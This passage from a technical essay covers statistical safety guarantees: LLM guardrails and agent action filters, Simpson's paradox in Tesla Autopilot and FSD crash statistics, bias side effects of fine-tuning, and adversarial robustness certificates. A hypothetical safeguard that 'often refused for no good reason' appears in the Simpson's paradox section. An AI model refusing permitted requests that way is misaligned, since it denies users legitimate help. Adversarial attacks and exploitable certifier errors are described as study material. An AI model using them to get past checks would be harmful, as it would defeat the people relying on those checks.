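*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) applies a similar correction to a safeguard that works while a language model is writing. A guardrail model checks the text after each claim, usually at the end of a sentence. If the claim looks unsafe, the system goes back and rewrites it. A setting called the backtrack threshold controls how readily it does this.

Developers can use C-SafeGen to calculate an upper bound on the risk for one configuration of its settings, or to find a set of configurations that all stay below a chosen risk. To find such a set, it divides the permitted chance of error among the configurations. The published proof assumes the tests are independent, which is doubtful if all configurations face the same prompts, but the union bound gives the same result without that assumption. In experiments with two sizes of Llama 3.1 and a risk limit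 of 0.10, every configuration tested had an average risk below the limit. A higher backtrack threshold made the risk lower and more stable.

The proof of the theorem for one configuration bounds only the expected risk, which is an average over answers, though the theorem's wording suggests that individual answers stay below the bound with high probability. The guardrail model also supplies the risk scores, so a kind of harm it doesn't recognise hardly affects the bound. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on how good this model is, and that a change in users' requests could undermine the guarantee.

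#### A guarantee for every model behind a filter

The number of candidates can even be infinite if they all depend on the same finite set of measurements. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) uses this to certify a filter that permits or blocks an AI agent's actions. Baheri and Wei describe the agent's situation by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it is inside a protected directory. They then tabulate how often each action in each situation led to each outcome.

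The union bound covers the rows of the table. If every row is within its margin of error, any calculation from the table can allow for those margins, including a calculation of the worst risk that any agent could create using permitted actions. The result therefore holds for every model placed behind the filter. Developers can also choose the filter using the same logs that certify it, because their choice doesn't affect whether the rows are within their margins.

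With two possible outcomes and 1,000 observations per row, the 95% margin widens from about 4.3 to 6.4 percentage points as the number of rows grows from one to 100. The number of models does not affect the margin. In a test with seven agents, six of them built on language models, Baheri and Wei recorded no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 episodes. The guarantee assumes that the chosen facts capture everything relevant to what happens next and that the outcomes don't depend on which model is acting. An online service that treats one company's agents differently could violate the second assumption.

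### Two spheres and a network that generalises well

The formula for K = 1 applies to a finished network tested on fresh data. Learning theorists often try to predict a network's performance on new data from its performance on the training data, which is harder. Training used those data to select the network, so they need a bound that covers every network training could have selected. Large networks can fit even random labels, so a bound for all possible networks is useless. Many researchers have therefore tried to bound only the networks that training tends to produce.

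Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, showed that this can fail too. They placed two classes of points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, one with a radius of 1 and the other with a radius of 1.1. They trained a network with 100,000 hidden units to tell the classes apart, using between about 4,000 and 65,000 examples. Its error on new points was small and fell as they added examples. They then constructed a data set that it got completely wrong:

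1. Take the training points and move each one straight in or out to the other sphere.
2. Give each point the label that is correct for its new sphere.
3. Test the network on these points. It misclassifies all of them, even when there are as many as 60,000.

Because the points are spread evenly over both spheres, this new set is as likely to be drawn as the original. A uniform convergence bound with 95% confidence may exclude 5% of all possible samples, but it must exclude the same 5% for every network. The original sample and its swapped version each have at most a 5% chance of being excluded, so by the union bound, there is at least a 90% chance that neither is. The bound must then cover a network with a true error near zero and a measured error of 100% on the swapped sample, so no uniform bound on the difference between the two errors can be much below 100%.

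Each network's measured error is accurate on nearly all samples, but the exceptions differ between networks. A guarantee for all networks at once fails because no single collection containing nearly all samples avoids every network's exceptions. It fails even if it covers only networks that training produces and whose true error is small.

Nagarajan and Kolter proved the corresponding result for a linear classifier, but the argument for the two spheres relies on errors they observed. When they trained on handwritten digits one example at a time, the test error fell as the training set grew, while two published bounds rose. Ten times as much data would reduce the error by about 63% and make the bounds nearly five times larger.

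#### Replies

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019) replied in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* that uniform convergence can still serve as one step in a proof. They replace the trained model with a surrogate that behaves similarly but keeps less information about its particular training data. Uniform convergence limits the gap between the surrogate's true and measured errors, and other methods limit how far the original's errors differ from the surrogate's. In an example modelled on Nagarajan and Kolter's, discarding a few bits of information is enough to make the proof work. Uniform convergence still doesn't apply directly to the original model.

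*Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy* (Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann, 2021) traces the effect on the spheres to the output bias, a constant that the network adds to its final result. A point's class depends only on its distance from the centre, but a network with a small bias relies too much on direction. A swapped point keeps its direction, so the network tends to give it the old label. The researchers proved that the effect occurs in a mathematical model of infinitely wide networks, and that a large enough bias or enough data can remove it. A larger bias also removed it in experiments with a network of ordinary width. The researchers conclude that the problem doesn't carry over directly to other datasets.

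That reply weakens the spheres as evidence about deep learning in general, but doesn't affect the proof for linear classifiers. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) overstates Nagarajan and Kolter's result in presenting it as a proof that all uniform bounds over a fixed set of networks must be vacuous in deep learning. They proved this only for particular examples, and said that uniform convergence might still work when training explicitly limits the network's weights. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) report that it is still unclear whether such explanations apply to practical networks, with serious results on both sides.

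In his doctoral thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), Nagarajan turned to estimating a network's accuracy on new data from unlabelled examples, without using uniform convergence.

#### What the spheres mean for safety claims

The swapped points make the network look worse than it is, but a safety claim has to guard against the opposite error, a true failure rate well above the measured one. Nagarajan and Kolter say their result wouldn't apply to a bound in that direction alone, although the existing methods they examined all bound the gap in both directions. In their examples, no network's true error can be far above its measured error, because every network's true error is near zero. A developer can't use that reasoning without already knowing the true error is small.

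A developer with a finished network can avoid the dispute by testing it on new data. But passing such a test doesn't rule out many errors. The network in the spheres example would pass because its average error is small, even though it gets tens of thousands of possible ordinary inputs wrong.

### How much uniformity a decision needs

The answer depends on which bounds must all be correct for the decision to be sound. A customer who writes in Polish relies only on the Polish bound, so 95% confidence in it is enough, as long as the chain didn't single out Polish because of its results. A regulator who approves a fixed list of languages and wants one limit that holds in all of them can use the largest of the separate bounds. But if the chain chooses which languages to launch after seeing the results, the regulator needs simultaneous confidence for all the languages the chain tested.

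Some decisions can tolerate a few wrong bounds. In 1995, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of errors among selected results. The chain could use it to aim to have no more than 5% of its launched languages exceed the advertised limit, on average. This is less demanding than requiring a 95% chance of no errors, but it still protects against launching in five languages and being wrong about all five.

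To work out how large the correction should be, a regulator would need to know how many contexts and safeguards the developer tried, including the ones it discarded. The regulator would also have to compare the harm from a wrong bound with the cost of more tests. For the chain, being confident that the rate is at most 0.3% in all 100 languages at once would take about 154,000 tests beyond the original 100,000. If customers ask 10,000 questions a year in a language where the true rate is 0.5% instead of 0.3%, that means 20 more dangerous doses a year.

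## When pooled safety figures disagree with the figures for each condition

An overall failure rate can put two systems in the wrong order even when every measurement is correct. Suppose two companies each test a safeguard on 10,000 prompts, but one uses mostly easy prompts and the other mostly hard ones. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Easy prompts | Hard prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
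| Safeguard A | 90 of 9,000 (1%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 290 of 10,000 (2.9%) |
| Safeguard B | 5 of 1,000 (0.5%) | 1,350 of 9,000 (15%) | 1,355 of 10,000 (13.6%) |

B fails less often than A on both easy and hard prompts, yet its overall failure rate is more than four times as high. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. If each test had contained half easy prompts and half hard ones, the overall failure rates would have been 10.5% for A and 7.75% for B.

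B can look worse even when the two tests differ less than this. If 10% of A's prompts are hard, B looks worse once 17% of its prompts are hard.

### Why the mixes have to differ

If system B has a lower failure rate than system A in every context, and both face the same mix of contexts, B also has the lower pooled rate. Let w(c) be the share of context c in that mix, and let rA(c) and rB(c) be the systems' failure rates in that context. A's pooled rate minus B's is the sum of w(c) × (rA(c) − rB(c)) over all contexts. Each difference in brackets is positive, and the shares can't be negative and add up to 1, so the sum is positive too.

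If the mixes differ, the gap between the averages has two parts:

1. The difference between the safeguards on A's mix, which is the sum of wA(c) × (rA(c) − rB(c)). In the example, this is 0.95 percentage points in B's favour.
2. The effect of the different prompts, which is the sum of (wA(c) − wB(c)) × rB(c). This is 11.6 points in A's favour.

Together they give the 10.65 points by which A appears to win, and almost all of that comes from the choice of prompts.

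Pooling can't break an upper bound that holds in every context, because the average under any mix of contexts can't exceed that bound. A's highest failure rate is also at least as high as B's, because A fails at least as often as B in B's worst context. Simpson's paradox can therefore mislead people who compare systems by their averages, but it doesn't affect a claim that a bound holds in every context.

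### Tesla Autopilot and the freeway

Tesla's Autopilot steers, brakes and controls speed while a human driver supervises. From 2018, Tesla published quarterly reports of how far its cars travelled between crashes, with and without Autopilot. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, examined eleven of these reports, up to March 2021. In these reports, the crash rate with Autopilot averaged 43% lower than the rate for people driving Teslas themselves with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, switched on.

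But people used Autopilot mostly on freeways, where crashes are less frequent per mile. In a study that recorded 25 Teslas equipped with Autopilot, 93% of the miles with Autopilot were on freeways, compared with 30% of the miles without it. Tesla didn't publish crash rates by road type, so Goodall took the difference in risk from another study that recorded about 3,500 American drivers, who crashed 2.01 times as often per mile off freeways as on them.

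These figures are enough to work out what the choice of roads would do by itself. Suppose Autopilot made no difference to safety on any road, and set the crash rate on freeways to 1. The overall rates would then be:

- With Autopilot: 0.93 × 1 + 0.07 × 2.01 = 1.07
- Without Autopilot: 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 2.01 = 1.71

The difference in roads alone would make the crash rate with Autopilot about 37% lower than the rate without it, which accounts for most of the reported 43% difference. Dividing the reported ratio, 0.57, by the ratio predicted from the roads, 0.63, gives a crash rate about 9% lower with Autopilot. Goodall made this adjustment for each quarter and found that the rate was 10% lower on average.

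The same mechanism causes Simpson's paradox, but here it usually shrinks the difference without reversing it. The difference reversed in two of the eleven quarters, both in 2019, when the adjusted crash rate was 7% and 9% higher with Autopilot.

The 10% depends heavily on the borrowed ratio of 2.01. If crashes were more than about 2.3 times as frequent off freeways as on them, the same calculation would show Autopilot to be more dangerous. The right ratio was hard to determine at the time. Tesla counted crashes in which an airbag or another restraint deployed, while the 2.01 also covers less serious crashes that drivers must report to the police. For airbag crashes alone, the study of 3,500 drivers found slightly higher rates on freeways, but it recorded only about nine such crashes. Goodall also had to treat every road with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour or more as a freeway in the Tesla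 data, much of which came from around Boston.

### Standardising to a stated mix

The usual remedy is standardisation, in which an analyst averages each system's failure rates over the same stated mix of contexts. A system that is better in every context then can't come out worse overall. The earlier weighting of human crash rates by Waymo's mileage in each city and year, based on Teoh and colleagues' data, was an example.

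Tesla has since published the figures by road type that Goodall lacked. They cover Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a more capable successor to Autopilot that also works on city streets but still needs a human supervisor. Hesse (2026) reports in *Tesla legt neue Sicherheitsdaten zu FSD in Europa vor* that Tesla released the data before a possible vote on EU approval and claimed that a crash is 4.1 times less likely with FSD than with manual driving. Member states may vote on December 15, according to the *Q&A* (2026) from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a watchdog group.

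The table comes from Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence for regulators. It covers North America from January to October 2025. A major collision is one in which an airbag or similar restraint deploys, and manual driving means driving a Tesla with active safety features.

| Road class | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD collisions per million miles | Manual collisions per million miles |
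|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63.1% | 45.7% | 0.118 | 0.213 |
| Arterial | 10.5% | 10.0% | 0.144 | 0.459 |
| Urban collector | 22.1% | 33.0% | 0.383 | 0.760 |
| Local access | 4.3% | 11.3% | 0.597 | 0.999 |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.200 | 0.507 |

The pooled collision rate is 61% lower with FSD than with manual driving. If FSD had kept its rate on each class of road but driven the manual mix of roads, it would have had 0.262 collisions per million miles, 48% below the manual rate. FSD has the lower rate in all four classes, so its pooled rate would be lower whenever both drove the same mix of roads.

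The 2024 data are less favourable. The pooled collision rate was 52% lower with FSD than with manual driving, but only 22% lower when standardised to the manual mix of roads. On local roads, FSD had slightly more collisions per mile than manual driving, though it had only 14 collisions there. Those 14 collisions account for more than a quarter of FSD's standardised rate, because local roads have a much larger share of manual miles than of FSD miles. Standardisation can therefore give a lot of weight to very little data. It also can't produce a rate for a context in which a system was never used.

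The result also depends on the mix of roads. On FSD's own mix in 2024, its collision rate was 33% lower than that of manual driving. The 22% figure is also correct, but it estimates the reduction if FSD took over the miles that people drive themselves, while the 33% figure is the reduction on the miles FSD already drove. An analyst therefore has to say which mix a standardised figure uses. When neither system is better in every context, the choice of mix can even determine which one has the lower overall collision rate.

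Pooled figures can also understate progress. FSD's pooled collision rate fell by 20% from 2024 to 2025, but its use shifted towards city streets, where collisions are more common. If FSD had been used on the same mix of roads as manual driving in both years, its rate would have fallen by 35%.

### Differences within a road type

Standardising by road type removes only the differences between road types. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023) found in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* that human crash rates depend on region, road type and vehicle type. Their benchmarks for driverless cars excluded freeways, where driverless taxis did not yet carry passengers. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) published the first freeway-specific benchmarks in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*. All five researchers work for Waymo, but the police and mileage records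 they used are public.

Researchers found that human drivers had 2.4 crashes with a reported injury per million miles on Atlanta's freeways and 0.7 on Phoenix's. Suppose a fleet of driverless cars matches those rates in both cities and does 90% of its freeway driving in Phoenix. Its overall rate would be 0.87. A human benchmark that weights the two cities equally would be 1.55, and someone who compared the fleet with that benchmark would conclude that the fleet was 44% safer.

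The effect of road type also depends on which crashes researchers count. Scanlon and colleagues cite official 2023 figures in which the US death rate per mile was 2.7 times higher on surface streets than on freeways. In Tesla's 2025 data, manually driven cars had 3.5 times as many major collisions per mile off highways as on them. With that ratio, Goodall's calculation would give a crash rate about a third higher with Autopilot than without it. This means the 10% improvement was never well established, but it isn't good evidence that Autopilot was dangerous, because the years and road definitions don't match.

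In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman raises broader objections to an earlier Tesla report, from November 2025, which claimed seven times fewer major collisions with FSD. He points out that the average car in that comparison was more than 12 years old. Teslas with active safety features were a fairer baseline, and against them the report's own figures gave FSD an advantage of about 1.8 times. He also objects that the report didn't make clear what counted as a highway, that people who pay for FSD may be safer drivers or live in areas with better roads, and that FSD may drive the easier miles. For example, it reportedly switches off in sun glare, which is dangerous for human drivers too. Koopman concludes that a fair comparison might or might not find FSD more dangerous than manual driving.

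The 2026 dashboard defines four classes of road and includes the comparison with newer Teslas, which resolves some of these objections. Those about drivers and easy miles remain. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet data don't control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation, and that the results are associations, not causal estimates.

Easier driving conditions could explain much of FSD's advantage on highways. Suppose difficult highway miles, such as those in heavy rain, have four times as many collisions per mile as easy ones, and make up 5% of FSD's highway miles but 30% of manual ones. FSD would then have 39% fewer collisions per mile on highways without being any safer in either kind of mile. The actual difference was 45%. These shares are invented, and a gap that wide may be unrealistic. FSD's advantage in 2025 is also larger than the one Goodall found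 for Autopilot and rests on much better data, so easier conditions are less likely to account for all of it, but a comparison by road class alone can't rule that out.

### Hidden losses in language models

A similar problem arises when researchers train a language model to correct one fault and then check for side effects. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, trained three small models to avoid gender bias and then tested them for other biases, including biases about age, religion and physical appearance. They used BBQ, a set of 58,492 multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. Half the questions are ambiguous. In one, parents are choosing between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and the model has to say who is a good preschool teacher. The right answer is that nobody can tell. The other half include enough information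 to answer.

With ambiguous and clear questions pooled, accuracy rose for every attribute in all three models. But on ambiguous questions about physical appearance, it fell in all three. The largest fall was in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B:

| Questions about physical appearance | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 57.6% | 43.3% |
| Clear | 68.0% | 88.2% |
| All | 62.8% | 65.7% |

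After training, the model was more likely to pick a person when it had no grounds to. It also got worse at ambiguous questions about disability and sexual orientation. Even the average over all attributes for ambiguous questions alone rose by 3.7 percentage points, so it did not show these losses.

In the test by Paraschou and colleagues, a large gain on clear questions outweighed a smaller loss on ambiguous ones. They link their findings to Simpson's paradox, but the test had the same half-and-half mix before and after training, so a true reversal was impossible. If more than about 59% of the questions people ask about appearance in practice are ambiguous, the training lowered the model's overall accuracy. The researchers trained and tested the models on questions from the same collection, so it is hard to tell how far the side effects would carry over to ordinary conversations.

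Benchmark scores can also move when researchers change the balance of topics. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) tested 36 models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. They used each model's predictions to group similar questions into subdomains, then removed questions that were too much alike, so that no subdomain dominated. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but shifted substantially on PubMedQA, which tests medical knowledge, and the shift was often statistically significant. The two results aren't fully comparable, because the researchers removed more questions, up to half, from benchmarks on which performance was uneven.

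They recommend that developers publish a measure called Harmony alongside each score. It works like this:

1. Give each subdomain a weight equal to its share of the questions, and reduce the weight if accuracy there is far from the overall accuracy.
2. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Calculate how evenly the weight is spread, on a scale from 0 (all in one subdomain) to 1 (equal everywhere).

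Harmony can take its highest value, 1, even when a model gets every question in one subdomain wrong. If a benchmark has two subdomains of equal size, and a model gets every question right in one and every question wrong in the other, both are equally far from the overall accuracy of 50%. They therefore keep equal weights, which gives a Harmony of 1. Uzunoğlu and colleagues intend the measure to complement the results for each subdomain, not replace them, and for a safety claim those separate results are the ones to look at first.

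### Choosing the contexts to split by

The figures for each context aren't always more trustworthy than the pooled ones, though they have seemed so so far. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has argued that we can't tell from the numbers alone which to use, because it depends on what causes what.

The table for safeguards A and B could have arisen in two ways. In the first, each company chose its prompts before testing, so the safeguards did not affect how difficult the prompts were. We should then compare the safeguards at each level of difficulty, and B is better. In the second, a company assigned its users to A or B at random, and all of them started with the same easy requests. B often refused for no good reason, so its users rephrased their requests until most of them were hard to judge. Because B caused the hard prompts, the pooled rates are the fair comparison, and A is better.

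Pearl's version of the proof that the order can't reverse therefore also requires that the choice of system not change the mix. An analyst should adjust for things that affect both which system people use and how likely a failure is, such as the weather. When estimating a system's total effect, the analyst shouldn't adjust for the system's own consequences. If the adjustment covers everything it needs to, standardising to a population's mix gives the failure rate there if everyone used the system.

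Controlling for a car's speed can hide harm that FSD causes, because speed affects how bad a crash is and FSD can choose its speed. Tesla has asked European regulators to let FSD exceed the detected speed limit in some cases to match the surrounding traffic. If FSD chose higher speeds than a human would and had worse crashes as a result, comparing only crashes at equal speeds would leave out the harm from the higher speeds. Controlling for bad weather doesn't have this problem, because FSD can't cause it.

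Deciding which system was in use is also hard when a driver takes over just before a crash. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was active at any time in the five seconds before it. Koopman notes that the US regulator's reporting rule uses 30 seconds, and that drivers can take much longer than five seconds to respond to an unexpected danger. If FSD creates a dangerous situation and the driver takes over ten seconds before the impact, Tesla's method counts the crash as manual driving.

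Splitting the data more finely still leaves the need for a causal argument. Each new split can reverse the order again, and enough splits leave too few failures in each context to compare.

### Data that would settle a comparison

Developers can easily solve this problem for safeguards on language models. They can run both safeguards on the same prompts, which makes Simpson's paradox impossible, and publish the failure rates for each kind of prompt so that customers can weight them by their own mix of prompts.

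Two cars can't drive the same mile in the same traffic, so researchers have to make the conditions as similar as they can. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that crash reports collected for regulators don't support comparisons by themselves. Anyone making a comparison should first state the outcome, how much opportunity each system had to fail, the conditions, and the alternative. For FSD, that would mean reporting collisions and miles for each combination of road type, region, weather and time of day, using the same definition of a collision for both kinds of driving, and including some information about the drivers.

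They also point out that the company with the most complete data has an interest in the result. Regulators have begun to deal with this. Alvarez (2026), in *Dutch RDW goes fully transparent on its Tesla FSD Supervised approval process*, reports that the Dutch vehicle authority had its own experts repeat Tesla's statistical analysis. Repeating the analysis can catch calculation errors, but not the effect of conditions missing from the data. In Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026), an investigator at the Swedish Transport Agency says the agency wouldn't base an assessment only on "aggregated safety claims". In the same article, a spokesperson for the European Transport Safety Council suggests that Tesla give its data to a university for independent verification.

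A randomised trial would be even more convincing. Tesla could randomly choose, for each trip, whether FSD is available to a driver who wants to use it. The two groups of trips would then have similar weather, glare and drivers on average, without anyone having to identify or measure these factors. If manual driving has 0.5 major collisions per million miles and FSD has 20% fewer, a trial with about 700 million miles in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more miles if drivers often left FSD off when it was available. FSD covered 1.9 billion miles in ten months of 2025, so a trial of this size is feasible. Detecting a 20% difference on local roads alone would take about 350 million miles on those roads in each group, more than four times the distance FSD drove on them in those ten months.

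## What a robustness certificate says about other inputs

The smallest context is a single input, such as one photograph. Researchers can sometimes prove that slightly altering the photograph would not change a model's answer. This proof, called a robustness certificate, covers a vast number of untested variations, but all of them are close to the tested photograph.

Interest in certificates comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model fail. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) cites a well-known case in which faint noise makes a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. It describes how, in the years that followed, researchers proposed defences and others found attacks that broke them. A certificate holds against every attack that changes the input by up to a stated size, including attacks that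 nobody has invented yet.

### Local robustness and its radius

A classifier is locally robust at an input x, with radius ε, if it gives every input within a distance ε of x the same label as x. For images, the distance is often the straight-line distance between their pixel values. If each value runs from 0 to 1, a distance of 1 can turn one value from black to white, or change 1,000 values by about 0.03 each.

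A certified radius is a radius for which local robustness has been proven. Finding the true radius exactly takes too much computation for large networks, so it may be larger than the certified one. Certified accuracy at radius ε is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certified radius of at least ε. It can underestimate robustness, whereas accuracy against known attacks can overestimate it, since a better attack could succeed on more inputs.

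A simple classifier labels a number x "high" if it is above zero and "low" otherwise. At x = 2, any change smaller than 2 preserves the label, but at x = 0.01 the change must be smaller than 0.01 to guarantee this. Every input except zero therefore has its own radius, |x|, but no single positive radius works for all of them. For any radius ε > 0, the input ε/2 is "high", and lowering it by ε/2, which is within the radius, makes it "low". The quantifiers are in the same order as in the xⁿ example, where every x below 1 had its own n but no single n worked for every x.

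Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) point out in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* that no useful classifier can be locally robust at every input, because some inputs will always be arbitrarily close to a boundary between labels. Suppose a factory certifies its weld inspection model on 500 photographs, each with a radius of 1. None of those certificates rules out that the next photograph lies right on the boundary between "sound" and "defective".

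The factory can't solve this by certifying more photographs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a comparison of volumes shows that covering all such images would take more than 10²⁹⁶⁰⁰⁰ certificates of radius 1. Real photographs of welds are a tiny part of that space, but nobody can describe that part precisely enough to cover it with certificates.

### Abstaining near the boundary

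Leino and colleagues let the classifier abstain, and call it globally robust at distance ε if, for any two inputs within ε of each other, it either gives both the same label or abstains on at least one. The threshold classifier meets this condition if it abstains whenever |x| is at most ε/2. Every "high" input is then above ε/2 and every "low" input is below −ε/2, so any two inputs with different labels are more than ε apart.

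This is a uniform claim, since one ε holds for all pairs of inputs. Changing the model, rather than finding a better proof about the old one, made the claim possible, but the new model leaves some inputs unanswered. If x is spread evenly from −1 to 1 and ε is 0.2, the classifier abstains 10% of the time. A model that always abstains is globally robust at any distance, so the claim is of little use without a figure for how often the model answers. As with withheld answers, abstaining also has to be safe, and when a classifier abstains in a car on a motorway, there may be nobody to ask.

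### A limit on how fast scores can change

An input's distance from the decision boundary is easy to see when the input is a single number, but nobody knows where the boundary runs in a large network. Leino and colleagues avoid having to locate it by using a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast a model's outputs can change as its input changes. If the bound is L, moving the input by a distance d moves the outputs by at most L × d.

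A classifier usually gives each label a score and picks the label with the highest one. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how to turn those scores into a certificate:

1. Run the model once and subtract the second-highest score from the highest. The result is the margin.
2. Divide the margin by L × √2. The result is a certified radius.

The √2 accounts for the fact that the top score can fall while the runner-up rises. If L is 1 and the two highest scores are 0.9 and 0.2, the margin is 0.7 and the radius is about 0.49. Leino and colleagues apply the same idea by adding an extra score to the model, which abstains when that score is the highest. The extra score equals the score the closest rival could reach if the gap narrowed as fast as the bound allows over a distance ε.

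The bound L depends only on the model's weights, so engineers can calculate it before running the model on any input. Each input then gets its certificate in a single pass, whether or not anyone has tested a similar input. The method uses no random sampling, so there is no probability of error to add up across inputs.

A useful L is hard to get. The simplest method multiplies the limits of the separate layers. If each of ten layers can at most double a change, the product is 1,024, even if the network as a whole never magnifies a change more than fivefold. The certified radius would then be about 200 times smaller than it could be. Researchers therefore design layers whose limit is 1 and train the model to produce wide margins. Brau and colleagues compared two networks on one small photograph. The ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but a change of about 0.07 could reduce it to zero. The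 network with a limit of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24.

A single L for all inputs doesn't have to give worse certificates than a separate limit around each input. Leino and colleagues prove that, for any finite set of inputs that a classifier can certify with separate limits, there is another classifier that gives them the same labels and certifies them all with one limit. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find this classifier, and a very large network might be needed to represent it.

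### Certificates from noisy votes

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, certify networks whose Lipschitz bound is unknown. Their method adds random noise to many copies of an input and lets the network vote on them. For one image, the calculation might go like this:

1. Choose the noise level σ, the standard deviation of the random amount added to each pixel value. Here it is 0.5.
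2. Run the network on 100 noisy copies to guess which label will win.
3. Run it on 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for that label. Suppose there are 99,000.
4. Calculate a lower bound on the label's true share of the vote, using one side of a Clopper-Pearson interval. With an error chance of 0.001, the bound is 98.9%.
5. Find the number of standard deviations below which 98.9% of a normal distribution lies, which is 2.29, and multiply it by σ. The certified radius is 0.5 × 2.29, or about 1.15.

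If the bound in step 4 is not above 50%, the method abstains.

The proof is based on the network that would be easiest to fool, given these votes. With two labels, that network has a flat boundary at right angles to the change. If noise carries 1.1% of the copies across the boundary, the boundary must be 2.29 standard deviations away, a distance of 1.15. An opponent who moves the image that far reaches the boundary, where the vote is tied. Any other network with the same votes keeps its label at least up to that distance. The threshold classifier has this kind of boundary, so the formula gives exactly |x| for it if the true share of votes is known.

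Cohen and colleagues also prove that this radius is the largest that the votes alone can guarantee. Any longer change to the image would flip the majority label of some network with the same votes. The votes at one image therefore don't guarantee the majority label of any image beyond the radius.

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, which decides by majority vote. A company that certifies this classifier but then runs the original network once per image to save money has no guarantee. Adding votes doesn't increase the radius much. If all 100,000 votes agreed, it would be about 1.9, and a million unanimous votes would raise it to about 2.2. More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise. In the 2019 tests on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, ordinary accuracy fell from 67% with σ at 0.25 to 44% with σ at 1.

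#### Counting the false certificates

For each image, the procedure has up to a 0.001 chance of issuing a false certificate. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet images, so by the union bound, the chance of at least one false certificate is at most 500 × 0.001, or 0.5. That guarantees only 50% confidence that all the certificates are sound. If each image gets fresh noise, the errors are independent and the guaranteed confidence rises to about 61%. A service that runs the procedure on a million images could issue as many as 1,000 false certificates on average.

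The chance that more than three of the 500 certificates are false is still below 0.2%. This is good enough for estimating certified accuracy, but not for someone whose safety depends on every certificate being correct.

The correction barely reduces the radius in this example. For 95% confidence in all 500 certificates together, each must have an error chance of 0.0001, which reduces the radius from 1.145 to 1.141. For a million certificates, the radius would be about 1.13. A developer who knows roughly how many inputs to expect therefore has little reason to omit the correction.

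### From certified test data to unseen inputs

Mangal and colleagues complain that researchers often don't say what certificates imply about a model's overall behaviour. They prove two theorems to address this, one about test data and one about checks during use.

The first theorem concerns an opponent who may change every input in any way, by up to ε. It shows that the model's average accuracy on the changed inputs is at least its certified accuracy on the originals. If the model labels an original correctly and has a certificate for it, the opponent can't change that label. The theorem assumes that the right answer doesn't change either. This is reasonable for photos of pandas, but it could fail for a photographed prescription, where an added speck could become a decimal point and change the dose.

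This claim holds for every opponent, but only on average over inputs. It also concerns the true certified accuracy, which developers have to estimate from a sample. In the 2019 tests, 49% of the 500 ImageNet images received the correct label with a certified radius of at least 0.5. The 95% lower confidence bound on this share for images from the same source is about 45%, and allowing for three false certificates lowers it by 0.6 percentage points. So the smoothed classifier should get at least about 45% of such images right, whatever an opponent does within that radius. The theorem does not identify these images before someone runs the certifier on them.

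The second theorem covers a model that runs the certifier on each input during use and answers only if the input passes. Suppose an opponent changes a photograph by at most ε. If the changed photograph passes, the original lies within the changed photograph's certified radius, so the model would have given the original the same label. This holds for any input that passes, regardless of its source or the deployment mix.

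An input that fails the check gets no guarantee, and Mangal and colleagues warn that an attacker could make inputs fail until the system is useless. The certifier also has to be fast. Smoothing took 110 seconds per ImageNet image in 2019, far too slow for a car. Checking with a Lipschitz bound adds almost no time to running the model.

#### Errors, other sources and larger changes

A certificate can be valid even when the model's answer is wrong. Brau and colleagues note that a model that is confidently wrong at an input stays confidently wrong throughout the certified radius. If the factory's model classifies a cracked weld as sound by a wide margin, that wrong answer will have a large certified radius. The second theorem protects against tampering with the photograph, but it doesn't ensure that the model detects the crack.

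The first theorem covers correctness only for inputs from the same source as the test data, so a factory that added a night shift would have to test again.

Many harmless changes are also far too large for the certificate to cover. Turning a photograph by a few degrees changes the values of many pixels, so the new image may be well outside the radius even though an inspector would see the same weld. Mangal and colleagues reply that resistance to tiny changes is a minimum requirement, and that methods developed for it also help with other changes. For example, researchers can bound the angle of rotation instead of the pixel values. But Mangal and colleagues doubt that anyone can define similarity in general. A second model could judge whether two images look alike, but an opponent might fool both models at once.

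### Errors in the certifier

Both theorems assume that the certifier is sound, meaning it never accepts an input at which the model isn't robust. The soundness proofs use real numbers, but computers store rounded ones. Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler, Syeda and Murray, who formally verified a certifier for globally robust networks in Dafny and, in the process, found exploitable errors in the program that Leino and colleagues had published. In one demonstration, a model was certified as robust on 98.42% of the test images of handwritten digits, yet an even larger share had adversarial examples within the certified distance.

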